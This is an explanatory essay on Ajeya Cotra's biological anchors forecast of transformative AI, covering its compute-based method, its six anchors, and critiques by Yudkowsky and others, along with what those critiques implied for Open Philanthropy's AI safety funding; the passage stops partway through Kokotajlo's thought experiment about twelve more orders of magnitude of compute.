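# Critiques of the biological anchors forecast and what they implied for long-horizon AI safety funding

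## The forecast and the funder that commissioned it

Biological anchors (Bio Anchors) is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence will change the world as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced it in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra used biological quantities, such as the speed of the human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI, then worked out when a developer could afford that much. Her estimate was around 2050, with very wide margins. Critics disputed both the method and the date. The best known, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2021 that nobody can date the arrival of AI this way and that it would probably come sooner.

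The argument mattered outside forecasting circles because Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. It belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money does the most good, and reducing the risk of a catastrophe from AI is one of the many causes it funds. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, put its wealth at $20 billion, "probably the majority of money in the field". That is one blogger's impression rather than a count of grants, and the $20 billion had to cover every cause the foundation supported. But if his impression is even roughly right, a researcher looking for a salary in AI safety around 2020 had few comparable funders to try.

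So this one funder's beliefs about timing mattered a good deal to applicants. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra said the most important threshold was whether somebody could make a convincing case that transformative AI had a chance in the "tens of percent" of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, the foundation would put more money into AI risk and spend it in a more opinionated way, since it could guess which companies would build the technology and what kind of system they would train. If there were no plausible story for its arrival in the next 30 years, the foundation would lean towards slow investments, such as work with high school students, and have less reason to talk to current machine learning researchers.

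The foundation had already taken a position on when such an AI might arrive before Cotra began. Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of such an AI within 20 years, which is why many of these discussions use the year 2036. Cotra told Filan that the foundation had been betting on this in the meantime, and that the report supported the bet.

### What the forecast was about

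Transformative AI (TAI) is software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution had. World economic growth rose about tenfold over the Industrial Revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850, so Cotra defined TAI as software that would make growth ten times faster again if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy grows by 2–3% a year. TAI would have to raise that to 20–30%, and the economy would double every few years instead of about every 25.

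This is a very high bar. Open Philanthropy cautioned that people who talk about AI bringing a "4th industrial revolution" usually mean a much smaller change. It also differs from the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. A collection of specialised programs could in principle be transformative without any of them being an AGI.

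A definition by economic impact doesn't specify what the software looks like, so nobody can estimate what it would cost to train. Cotra therefore used a stand-in, a single trained model good enough that many copies working across the economy would produce the tenfold acceleration. Cotra had in mind a "virtual human" that could do what a remote worker does about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. Cotra told Filan that software with that impact might come earlier than this stand-in, for instance through several cheaper specialised models, or later, if developers had the computing power but lacked the data or training environments.

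### From a brain to a training run

People were forecasting AI by comparing computers with the brain long before the report. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain, extended the trend in computing prices, and expected AGI when such a machine became affordable. These forecasts tended to put AGI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that they left out most of the cost. A computer fast enough to run a mind is of little use without the right program, and in modern machine learning, finding that program means training a model by running it on enormous numbers of examples while adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour.

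The forecast measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

Cotra began by estimating the brain's computing speed, relying on a report by a colleague, Joe Carlsmith. The central estimate is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does the work of perhaps one to ten FLOP. Neurons may do more computation internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer of them than synapses, so each would need to do about a thousand times as much work as a synapse before this computation dominated the total.

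Cotra estimated that a transformative model would run at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times the estimate for the brain. Cotra reasoned that human designs tend to be about a hundred times less efficient than evolved ones, as with cameras and eyes, but that a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which might save a factor of ten. Cotra acknowledged that this adjustment was a judgement call.

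The training cost then follows from a formula in Cotra's report:

Training FLOP = F × H × (K × Pᵅ)

F is the model's speed in FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much material as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters. The term in brackets is the number of training examples, which grows as a power of P. K and α come from experiments on existing models. H is the horizon length, which is how long the model must run before it gets feedback on how well it did.

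At median values, a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, based on existing neural networks. That is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. With α at about 0.8, a model of that size needs about 10¹³ examples. Multiplying that by 10¹⁶ gives a total of 10²⁹ FLOP for every second of horizon. The report's figures are roughly ten times higher, probably because Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions and not just their medians.

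The remaining term is H, the horizon length, which Cotra called the biggest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customer service calls mostly has to learn to produce sensible English, and it can find out within a word or so whether its guess was right, so its horizon is very short. Picking up an entirely new skill over months is at the other extreme. If a model can only learn to do that by trying, waiting months and seeing the result, each example takes millions of times more compute. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Because training compute is proportional to H, that range alone spreads the estimate over about eight orders of magnitude.

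### The six anchors and their weights

Because of this uncertainty, Cotra's report splits the brain-based estimate into short-, medium- and long-horizon versions. It adds three estimates that use biology differently, for a total of six anchors. Each anchor's weight is Cotra's probability that it describes the least compute-intensive way to train a transformative model with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
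|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Model somewhat larger than a brain; horizon from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Same speed, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes; horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
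| Long-horizon neural network | Horizon from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of the above | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is based on a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. That is ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra raised the figure because human designs are less efficient than evolved ones. She still gave the anchor little credence, because if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model already, or at least made a great deal of money trying. She therefore ruled out any requirement below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of requirements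 up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a nematode worm. By this estimate, AlphaStar's whole training run amounts to less than one second of evolution and should have produced something about as capable as a tiny jellyfish. Cotra took AlphaStar's ability to play StarCraft as a sign that engineers can do far better than evolution did.

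Cotra set the weights by working downwards through the table's compute requirements. She treated the long-horizon anchor as a "naive default", on the conservative side, and gave an 80% chance that that much compute or less would be enough. Adding the evolution anchor raised this to 90%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low, in which case the model assumes no TAI this century. Cotra thought a reasonable person might put that possibility at 25%, but could not see a defence of 50%. The weights are informed guesses, and the report describes them as debatable.

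Later accounts do not always match Cotra's report. A 2022 visual guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, giving them 15% and 20% instead of 20% and 15%. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* lists five anchors and puts evolution at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the report's median. These errors have little effect on the overall forecast, because the middle of the distribution falls in the medium-horizon anchor either way, but the original report is the better source for arguments about a particular anchor.

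### When somebody could afford it

The other half of the model covers supply, and Cotra spent much less time on it. Three trends make an initially unaffordable training run affordable over time.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra assumed that it would halve the training requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a total saving of between two and five orders of magnitude. Cotra also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of about two million. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and to double in cost every two years after that, up to a ceiling of 1% of the yearly output of the world's largest economy. Cotra based this ceiling on a comparison with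 the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

It is convenient to combine these trends into effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If better algorithms make each FLOP go twice as far, effective compute doubles even though nobody has bought a new chip. Suppose effective compute grows by the same factor every year. Then the wait until a given training run becomes affordable is

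years to wait = log(required compute ÷ available compute) ÷ log(yearly growth of effective compute)

A requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's distribution, is twelve orders of magnitude above 10²³, about the size of the largest training runs in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast assumed growth of 3.6 times a year, or 0.556 orders of magnitude. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 21.6 years (12 ÷ 0.556), so the run would become affordable around 2042.

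Every extra order of magnitude in the requirement adds only 1.8 years to the wait, so the ten orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and evolution anchors add 18 years. An error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the entire wait.

The figure of 3.6 also looks high for Cotra's own assumptions. Spending that doubles every two years grows 1.41 times a year, and hardware costs that halve every 2.5 years contribute a factor of 1.32. The report's fastest pace of algorithmic progress contributes another 1.41, which brings the product to about 2.6. At that rate, closing the same gap takes more than 28 years. Cotra projected faster spending growth between 2020 and 2025, so neither rate fits the whole period, but 21.6 years is best read as a simple baseline, not a reconstruction of the report.

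The real model replaces the single requirement with a distribution that spans about 22 orders of magnitude, and for each year it gives the probability that the requirement has fallen below what somebody could buy. Supply follows one fixed path, which levels off when spending reaches its ceiling around 2040. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year, so the wait for the more expensive anchors is much longer than the simple formula implies.

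### The result, and what the funder made of it

The model gives a 10% chance that a transformative training run is affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, according to the table in Epoch AI's guide. The 2100 figure is well below 100% partly because the model reserves 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low, and partly because some of the most expensive runs would still be unaffordable then. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

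For a funder deciding what to support in 2020, the chance of TAI by 2036 is perhaps more interesting than the median. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares the chances Cotra got from three sets of inputs: 18% with Cotra's best guess, 2% with conservative inputs and 45% with aggressive ones. The same person using the same method could therefore reach very different estimates depending on the inputs.

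Karnofsky called the report the most informative forecast available, but his own 2021 estimates were a little later: at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers on his blog Cold Takes, he meant AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. That is close to Cotra's definition, but it describes what the AI does rather than how fast the economy grows.

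Cotra and Karnofsky were both careful about what they claimed for the model. Cotra wrote that it was "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI" (TAI), but rather when the computation for one particular route to it would be attainable if trends continued as usual. Cotra expected the model's probabilities to be too high for the next few years, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays even when the computing power was available, and too low for the distant future, by which time somebody would probably have found another route. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, Cotra treated the output as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* described the report as "a tool for informing AI timelines", meaning probability distributions over the year in which TAI arrives. He put more emphasis than Cotra did on reading it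 as a soft upper bound, a date by which TAI is likely because one expensive route would be affordable. The announcement of Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* included a warning that the report's conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view".

The question about funding is whether the objections to this forecast showed that Open Philanthropy, and the funders and researchers who listened to it, gave too little weight to near-term worlds, meaning futures in which TAI arrives within about 15 years of the decision to make a grant. Showing that 2050 was too late would not settle this, because a funder can hold a median of 2050 and still spend most of its money on the chance that TAI comes by 2036. Cotra's account of the foundation's thinking in 2021 suggests that this chance was what it cared about. The critics' case on funding therefore depends on how the foundation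 used the forecast as well as on whether the forecast was sound.

The exchange ran over more than five years, and by July 2022 there was enough of it for Aldred (2022), in *AI timelines by bio anchors*, to collect the main pieces in one place. The dates that matter most are these:

- **September 2020:** Cotra posts the draft report and asks for comments.
- **August 2021:** Karnofsky publishes his summary for lay readers.
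- **Late 2021:** Karnofsky defends the upper-bound reading in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Yudkowsky publishes his attack on the method, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.
- **23 December 2021:** Karnofsky replies to Yudkowsky.
- **August 2022:** Cotra moves the median forward from 2050 to 2040.
- **20 December 2025:** Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, reopens the argument with the charge that bad timelines had been "in control of funding", and invites readers to prove him wrong.

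## Whether brains and evolution say anything about the computing power AI needs

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's attack on the forecast, is a long dialogue in which he argues with imaginary versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. Writing their lines himself makes it easier for him to win, but his central argument doesn't depend on the format. He thinks nobody can work out when AGI will arrive by measuring a brain, however carefully, because the date depends on two other things that nobody knows how to measure.

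### The missing graphs

Yudkowsky treats the timing of AGI as depending on three factors: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power an AGI would need at each level of knowledge. Available computing power has grown steadily enough to plot on a graph. Knowledge also grows, but nobody has found a sensible unit for it. As it grows, the computing power required falls. Somebody who understood intelligence perfectly might need only a small computer, but an absurdly large one could produce an AGI without any such understanding, by rerunning evolution. Yudkowsky is sure that the available computing power will eventually meet the falling requirement and somebody will build an AGI, but he denies that anyone can predict when by plotting only one of the two.

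He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the law were exactly true and the cleverest people alive had IQs of 190, the danger would arrive in 15 years if the minimum today were 200, and in 60 years if it were 230. Nobody knows the minimum, so even a perfectly accurate trend can't be used to predict when the danger will arrive.

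Cotra's model uses price and spending trends for hardware, a halving time for algorithmic progress, and the anchors for the amount of computing power required. Yudkowsky objects that two of these three inputs are guesses about things nobody understands.

How much this matters depends on how far off the guesses could be. At the simple growth rate of 3.6 times a year, an error of three orders of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by about five and a half years. That is tolerable in a forecast with 21 years between its 10% and 50% dates. The imaginary Moravec defends himself in the same way, pointing out that an error of three orders of magnitude would move his date by only ten years.

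Yudkowsky's argument works only if the uncertainty is far larger than that, and he believes it is. He likes to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build an AI on a 1995 home computer. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the dialogue, suggested that better software could change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude. At 1.8 years per order of magnitude, 20 orders come to 36 years, which is longer than the whole wait Cotra forecast.

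Yudkowsky also argues that a mind could run on much less computation than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain must do many things in parallel that a chip could do one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't true in general. He adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. One commenter disputed the physics, and another replied that energy efficiency was irrelevant to how many operations a mind needs. That reply also weakens Yudkowsky's argument from the half-million figure, which measures energy efficiency. Karnofsky read Yudkowsky as expecting AGI software to be well over 100 times as efficient as the brain, and wouldn't bet on that happening in the coming decades, whatever is possible in principle.

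### Moravec, evolution and 20 watts

The dialogue opens with Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which used the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, to estimate that the whole brain does about 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec projected that supercomputers would be that fast by about 2010, and they reached that speed in 2008. According to Yudkowsky, Moravec concluded that strong AI would also arrive in about 2010. That forecast was wrong, even though his hardware projection was almost exactly right and his brain estimate was only two orders of magnitude below Carlsmith's.

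Cotra said Moravec's forecast went wrong because it left out the computation needed for training, which Yudkowsky thinks is unfair to Moravec. In 1988 people wrote a chess program and ran it, and nobody could have known that AI developers would one day use millions of times more computation to train a program than to run it. He thinks Cotra was just as badly placed to foresee the next change of method.

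It isn't clear that Moravec predicted 2010. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped Cotra with the report, quoted a passage in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to be powerful enough before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to catch up by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of large effects somewhere between those dates. Another commenter found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028. In 2026 Astral Codex Ten put current estimates for AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If the commenters read the book correctly, Moravec's forecast, which Yudkowsky used as his leading example of failure, may turn out to be rather good.

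In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky defended Moravec's prediction even on the earlier reading, which puts it at 2010 to 2020. He argued that it should be compared with what most people believed at the time, which was that nothing of the sort was close enough to think about. Moravec was closer to the truth than they were if TAI arrives around 2060, Karnofsky's own median, and looks better still if it arrives between 2025 and 2040, the range Karnofsky inferred for Yudkowsky.

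This is a reasonable defence of Moravec's conclusion, but it gives little support to his method, because anybody who had guessed 2015 without studying the retina would pass the same test. Still, critics of the dialogue were right to ask what the alternative was. Naming a method that has done better helps to show that another never works, and Yudkowsky names none. He thinks people should not expect good information about timing until AGI is very close.

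Yudkowsky's other historical case is a calculation he remembers from about 2006. Somebody on the internet had added up all the computation that animal brains performed before modern humans existed and concluded from the total that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky says he has forgotten the exact figure but puts it at about 10⁴³ operations. Cotra's evolution anchor uses the same reasoning with a total a hundred times lower. Yudkowsky considers any such total irrelevant, because researchers who think about what they are building will use computation in a completely different way from natural selection.

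Yudkowsky points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI should arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. That comparison is plainly silly because we know that neurons get their energy from food and chips get theirs from an electric current. He argues that brains and AIs use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts only sounds sensible because we know so little about how either uses it. In his phrase, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". If he is right, choosing a better biological quantity can't repair an argument that picks something the brain uses and predicts AGI when machines have as much of it. He therefore thought Cotra repeated the same mistake when she moved from the computation needed to run a mind to the computation needed to train one.

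The analogy shows that matching a brain's resources proves nothing by itself, but not that computation is as poor a guide as electricity. Karnofsky listed his conditions for taking a forecast based on power seriously. Forecasters would need a way to exclude wasted power, and AI would have to improve systematically as its useful power consumption rose. Machines would need to have shown insect-like abilities at roughly insect levels of power, and to be starting to see and recognise speech as they came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power. There would also have to be no better measure, and Karnofsky thought computation was better.

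His claim about systematic improvement was well supported, since models do get better with more computation. The comparison with insects is much weaker. Cotra judged that AlphaStar had about as much computing power as a honeybee and seemed about equally impressive, to which Astral Codex Ten replied, "Impressive at what?" Yudkowsky similarly objected that if hardware were most of what was needed, supercomputers should have been better at matching spiders' vision and agility.

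Karnofsky also couldn't see how the evolution figure could be irrelevant. He thought it reasonable to reject 10⁴³ as a median, but argued that people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. However, the figure counts only brains, and a developer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* notes that Cotra believed brains would account for most of the computation but did not sound very confident.

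*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to Astral Codex Ten, criticizes this style of estimation more broadly. If you multiply five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, some errors cancel, and the answer is typically off by a bit less than a factor of five. The method can work for familiar questions, such as how effective malaria nets are, but it fails if one guess concerns something you don't understand, because that guess can be off by any amount. The post takes the nematodes as a sign that this had happened, because they make up more than 90% of the evolution total even though what an individual worm computed has no obvious bearing on how humans became intelligent.

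Astral Codex Ten had already argued that the strange anchors make no difference because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. This supports the median estimate, but a funder worried about 2036 cares about the early tail of the distribution, where the lifetime and short-horizon anchors matter most and the high evolution anchor does not offset them.

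### The input that grew

Yudkowsky compared Moravec to a man who searches for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, in effect defended this approach in the most popular comment on the dialogue. He pointed out that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour had grown by only a few. He also thought hardware explained more of the progress than labour did, partly because more computing power lets researchers run more experiments and makes better algorithms worth using. A good forecast should consider computation, labour and time, but it makes sense to study computation most closely.

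Some of the evidence came from chess, where Christiano asked how much cheaper it would have been to win the 1995 world computer championship with later technology. Modern algorithms would have cut the winner's computing costs by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by a factor of much more than 1,000. But he noted that software looks much more important if the goal is to reach the standard of 2015, because the old programs could hardly have reached that level on any amount of hardware.

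Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, pressed this point, arguing that nobody could match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by giving a few more computers to earlier search methods. Mark Xu answered that every algorithm has a range within which extra computation helps, and that new algorithms matter mostly because they extend that range. If researchers usually find the next algorithm soon after the hardware for it exists, then hardware determines how fast AI advances, even though the algorithms are necessary.

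Kosoy saw that this could justify some of the anchors but not the most important ones, the three neural network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight. Those anchors estimate how much computation it would take to train a brain-sized model with the algorithms of 2020. On Xu's account, those algorithms might stop improving long before models reach that size, and their replacements could need quite different amounts of computation. So Shulman's argument is a good reason to watch computation, and probably the best answer to the 20-watt analogy, but it doesn't show how much computation is enough, which is where Yudkowsky's objection started.

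### Kidneys, leaves and solar panels

Cotra based her assumption that human designs are less efficient than evolved ones on comparisons by Christiano. He paired human inventions with natural counterparts that serve the same purpose, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and estimated how much they differed in efficiency. If the gap is usually a few orders of magnitude whatever the purpose, perhaps it will be similar for minds.

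Astral Codex Ten said this made the whole exercise "feel less mystical", but noted that the estimates spanned five orders of magnitude and didn't look stable over time. Human solar power had been several orders of magnitude worse than nature's a few decades before the post, and might be better a few decades after it.

David Schneider-Joseph made a more damaging objection in 2026, which *Open Thread 422* on Astral Codex Ten reprinted because its author hadn't heard it before. Cotra had estimated that 2020's technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. But most of the comparisons behind that estimate had nothing to do with machine learning, so they would have given a very similar figure for the algorithms of 2000 or 2040. The exercise was meant to estimate how much computing power a transformative model would need with the methods of one particular year.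 A kidney machine, for example, is no evidence of how much anybody knew about building minds in 2020, which makes this a concrete case of Yudkowsky's problem of unmeasured knowledge.

Even sympathetic readers think this part of the argument is weak. Rohin Shah, who had previously worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, defended the report in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2025 post. He called its approach the worst form of timelines prediction except for all the others that people had tried. Yudkowsky asked why people should expect to learn anything about machines from brains, and Shah replied that people had tried this style of reasoning on a few cases where they knew the answer, and "it seems like it kinda sorta works".

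In the same comment, Shah conceded that the argument was "kind of crazy" in some absolute sense. He worried about the claim that the gap between natural and artificial things is about the same across fields at any given time. The only evidence for it was an eight-page document, and he didn't think he could repeat the analysis from it.

He then described what would persuade him. The forecasters would have to state exactly which measures should show a constant gap, since clearly not all of them do, and explain why they compared brains and neural networks by size rather than by the computation each uses to learn. They would also need more precise estimates and more examples. They could repeat the comparison with technology from 1950 or 2000, because a constant gap implies that different technologies should catch up with nature at about the same rate, and nobody seems to have checked whether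 they do.

Shah also wanted a theory of why the gap should be constant, and sketched one. Evolution and human engineers both search through enormous numbers of possible designs, and both remain far from the best one. If a searcher's success depends mostly on how many of those designs it has effectively covered, the gap between evolution and engineers should be about the same for an eye as for a mind. Researchers could then ask whether such a theory applies to AI. Shah didn't blame Open Philanthropy for leaving all of this undone, because few people could do it and many of them had more useful work to do.

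Another participant in the thread pointed out that you can find a slightly crazy argument like this for almost any year, so finding one for 2050 is hardly evidence for 2050. Shah replied that people who start with almost no idea can reasonably change their minds a lot in response to weak evidence, provided it has some connection with reality. That seems right for many readers in 2020, who had nothing better to go on. It doesn't apply to those who already had separate reasons to expect AGI sooner. Karnofsky had told Yudkowsky that the report contained no positive argument for such people to change their minds.

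### Always thirty years away

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the forecast's date. Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, is that any forecast of strong AI will put it thirty years in the future. Cotra's 2020 report fits the law, with a median of about 2050. Yudkowsky suspected that thirty years is just what sounds reasonable to forecasters, and that a model with enough adjustable inputs will end up producing that answer. His suspicion has some merit, because the model's probability of TAI by 2036 changed a lot with its inputs.

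Platt's law holds only loosely, though. Moravec's 1988 forecast looked 22 years ahead, if his date was 2010. In 2001, Ray Kurzweil forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2023, also 22 years ahead. The writer Vernor Vinge did say "within thirty years" in 1993, but he cited Platt's law in the same speech and may have been joking.

Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the dialogue, plotted the law on a chart of past forecasts collected by the research group AI Impacts and thought it fitted well enough for a half-joking rule. Karnofsky disagreed, predicting in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that a proper trend line would put a typical 2020 forecast more than thirty years out. Barnett ran the regression and agreed. When he removed every forecast later than 2100, a step he called arbitrary, the law looked better and the median forecast was 25 years out. Karnofsky added that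 his own median was 40 years away, and that several people he knew had read the same analysis and arrived at 15 years or less.

Karnofsky also pointed out that forecasters may have been right to keep predicting that AGI was "a few decades" away. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, everyone who said "in thirty years" between 1995 and 2010 was wrong by at most 15 years. Platt's law is a reason to check whether Cotra's judgement calls were biased towards a comfortable answer, but it can't show that the answer was wrong, let alone whether it was too early or too late.

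### "Uninformative" and "too late"

Towards the end of the dialogue, Yudkowsky has the imaginary Open Philanthropy point out that two of his claims don't fit together easily. If a brain-sized model trained the way Cotra described would work, then methods that need less computing power will probably come first and her date is too late, but the report is still informative because it gives a date by which AGI is likely. If such a model might not work at all, the report sets no such limit, and nobody can tell from the report alone whether 2050 is too late or too early.

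Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this and revised his position to say that people could learn very little from the biological estimate about when AGI will arrive. Separately, based on his own model of the world, he thought the report's dates were too late.

Only the claim that the forecast was too late bears directly on scenarios where AI arrives soon. If Open Philanthropy had accepted in 2021 that the anchors were worthless, it would have gone back to its earlier view, Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036. Cotra's best guess for the same year was 18%, so discarding her report would have given the foundation, if anything, slightly less reason to prepare for an early arrival. The history in the dialogue doesn't support an earlier date either. As Astral Codex Ten observed, Moravec expected AI too soon, so Yudkowsky had to argue that Cotra had made the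 opposite mistake.

Yudkowsky shows that doubt is no reason to move a forecast towards 2050. A character called Humbali keeps asking what happens if Yudkowsky is wrong, and insists that an uncertain person should adopt a wide distribution with a median about thirty years away. Yudkowsky answers that a distribution with a median 50,000 years away would be wider still, yet it would imply about 99% confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years. Uncertainty doesn't favour any particular date, including 2030, so an early forecast also needs positive evidence.

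Yudkowsky argued mainly that researchers would look for methods that need less computation and find them. He also offered a version of the argument based on biology, which uses a scale running from the computation needed to rerun evolution down to the computation needed to run one brain. Gradient descent, the method of training a neural network through many small adjustments, had already moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude away from evolution, and further discoveries should move it closer to the brain. One commenter objected that Cotra's model already accounted for such discoveries, since its requirement falls every year with algorithmic progress. This version also uses the same anchors that Yudkowsky had just told everyone to discard. He admitted this and said he was offering it to people who were going to make the mistake anyway.

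By 2026 Astral Codex Ten had concluded that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. It traced most of the error to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, and found that measuring progress by computation had worked well. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* also credits Yudkowsky's criticism of the method, arguing that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct. But a sound method with one bad input can also produce a date twenty years too late, so the lateness is much better evidence that the dates were wrong than that the anchors were meaningless.

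A funder who agreed with Yudkowsky in 2021 would still have had trouble acting on his view. He thought that naming particular years was harmful and declined to give a distribution, saying only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". That could mean 2030, which would make TAI by 2036 more likely than not, or 2042, which could fit a probability of TAI by 2036 not much higher than the one Cotra had already given.

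## Objections to the estimated cost of training

Yudkowsky wanted people to discard the calculation. Other critics kept it but argued that Cotra had used the wrong inputs, especially for the training compute requirement, which is the total FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. The implications of these objections for a funder are easier to see, because changing an input changes the forecast dates.

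### The cost of slow feedback

In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the horizon length, which is the time before feedback arrives. At the report's median values, each second of horizon adds about 10³⁰ FLOP. The short-horizon anchor's range has a logarithmic midpoint of 32 seconds, which gives 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The long-horizon midpoint is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, or one year, which gives 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

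The model is the same size in both cases and sees the same number of examples. Waiting a year for feedback instead of half a minute makes training a million times more expensive, which is six orders of magnitude. At the simple growth rate of 3.6 times a year, that adds about 11 years to the wait. (Cotra's text gives rounder medians of 10³¹ and 10³⁸, and Epoch AI's guide has 10³² and 10³⁷. All four are within about half an order of magnitude of this calculation.)

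The number of parameters is uncertain too, but it matters less. Existing networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra thought 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would be enough to match human speech and reactions. A transformative model could therefore have from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. This range of four orders of magnitude changes the estimated training compute by about three, because the number of training examples grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

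Cotra guessed that short-horizon models could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the paid work people did in 2020. Her examples included a coding model that developers would reward whenever its code ran without errors or passed its tests. She thought a transformative model might need longer horizons, because evolution shaped some human abilities over generations that lasted years, possibly including the ability to learn difficult new skills.

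A long task doesn't necessarily have a long horizon, however. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, Cotra defined the "effective" horizon as the average amount of data a model must process to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10¹³ one-second examples and then on 10,000 tasks that each last a year. The year-long tasks add only 3% to the cost of training. The disagreement is about whether 10,000 such tasks would be enough or the model would need trillions. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a 2023 paper that tested the question experimentally, uses "horizon length" to mean how far ahead the training algorithm looks for rewards, which is only one of the things that determine Cotra's multiplier.

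### A trillion times more computing power

Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher studying AI timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, thought Cotra's report was the best thing written on the subject. In a review posted under the *Draft report on AI timelines*, he compared it to a proper climate model, and other methods to extending a line through past temperatures. He liked that it could accommodate almost any belief. For instance, someone who thinks data is scarcer than computing power can enter a higher requirement and lower it over time as fast as data collection improves.

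He went through the report listing his disagreements with Cotra and found that many of them hardly changed the answer. The one that mattered most was how much probability to put on low requirements. To bring this out, Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagined that in 2016 a fairy had made every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind would then have spent 10³⁵ FLOP on AlphaStar instead of 10²³. He suggested five things that researchers could build by the end of 2020 with the ideas they already had:

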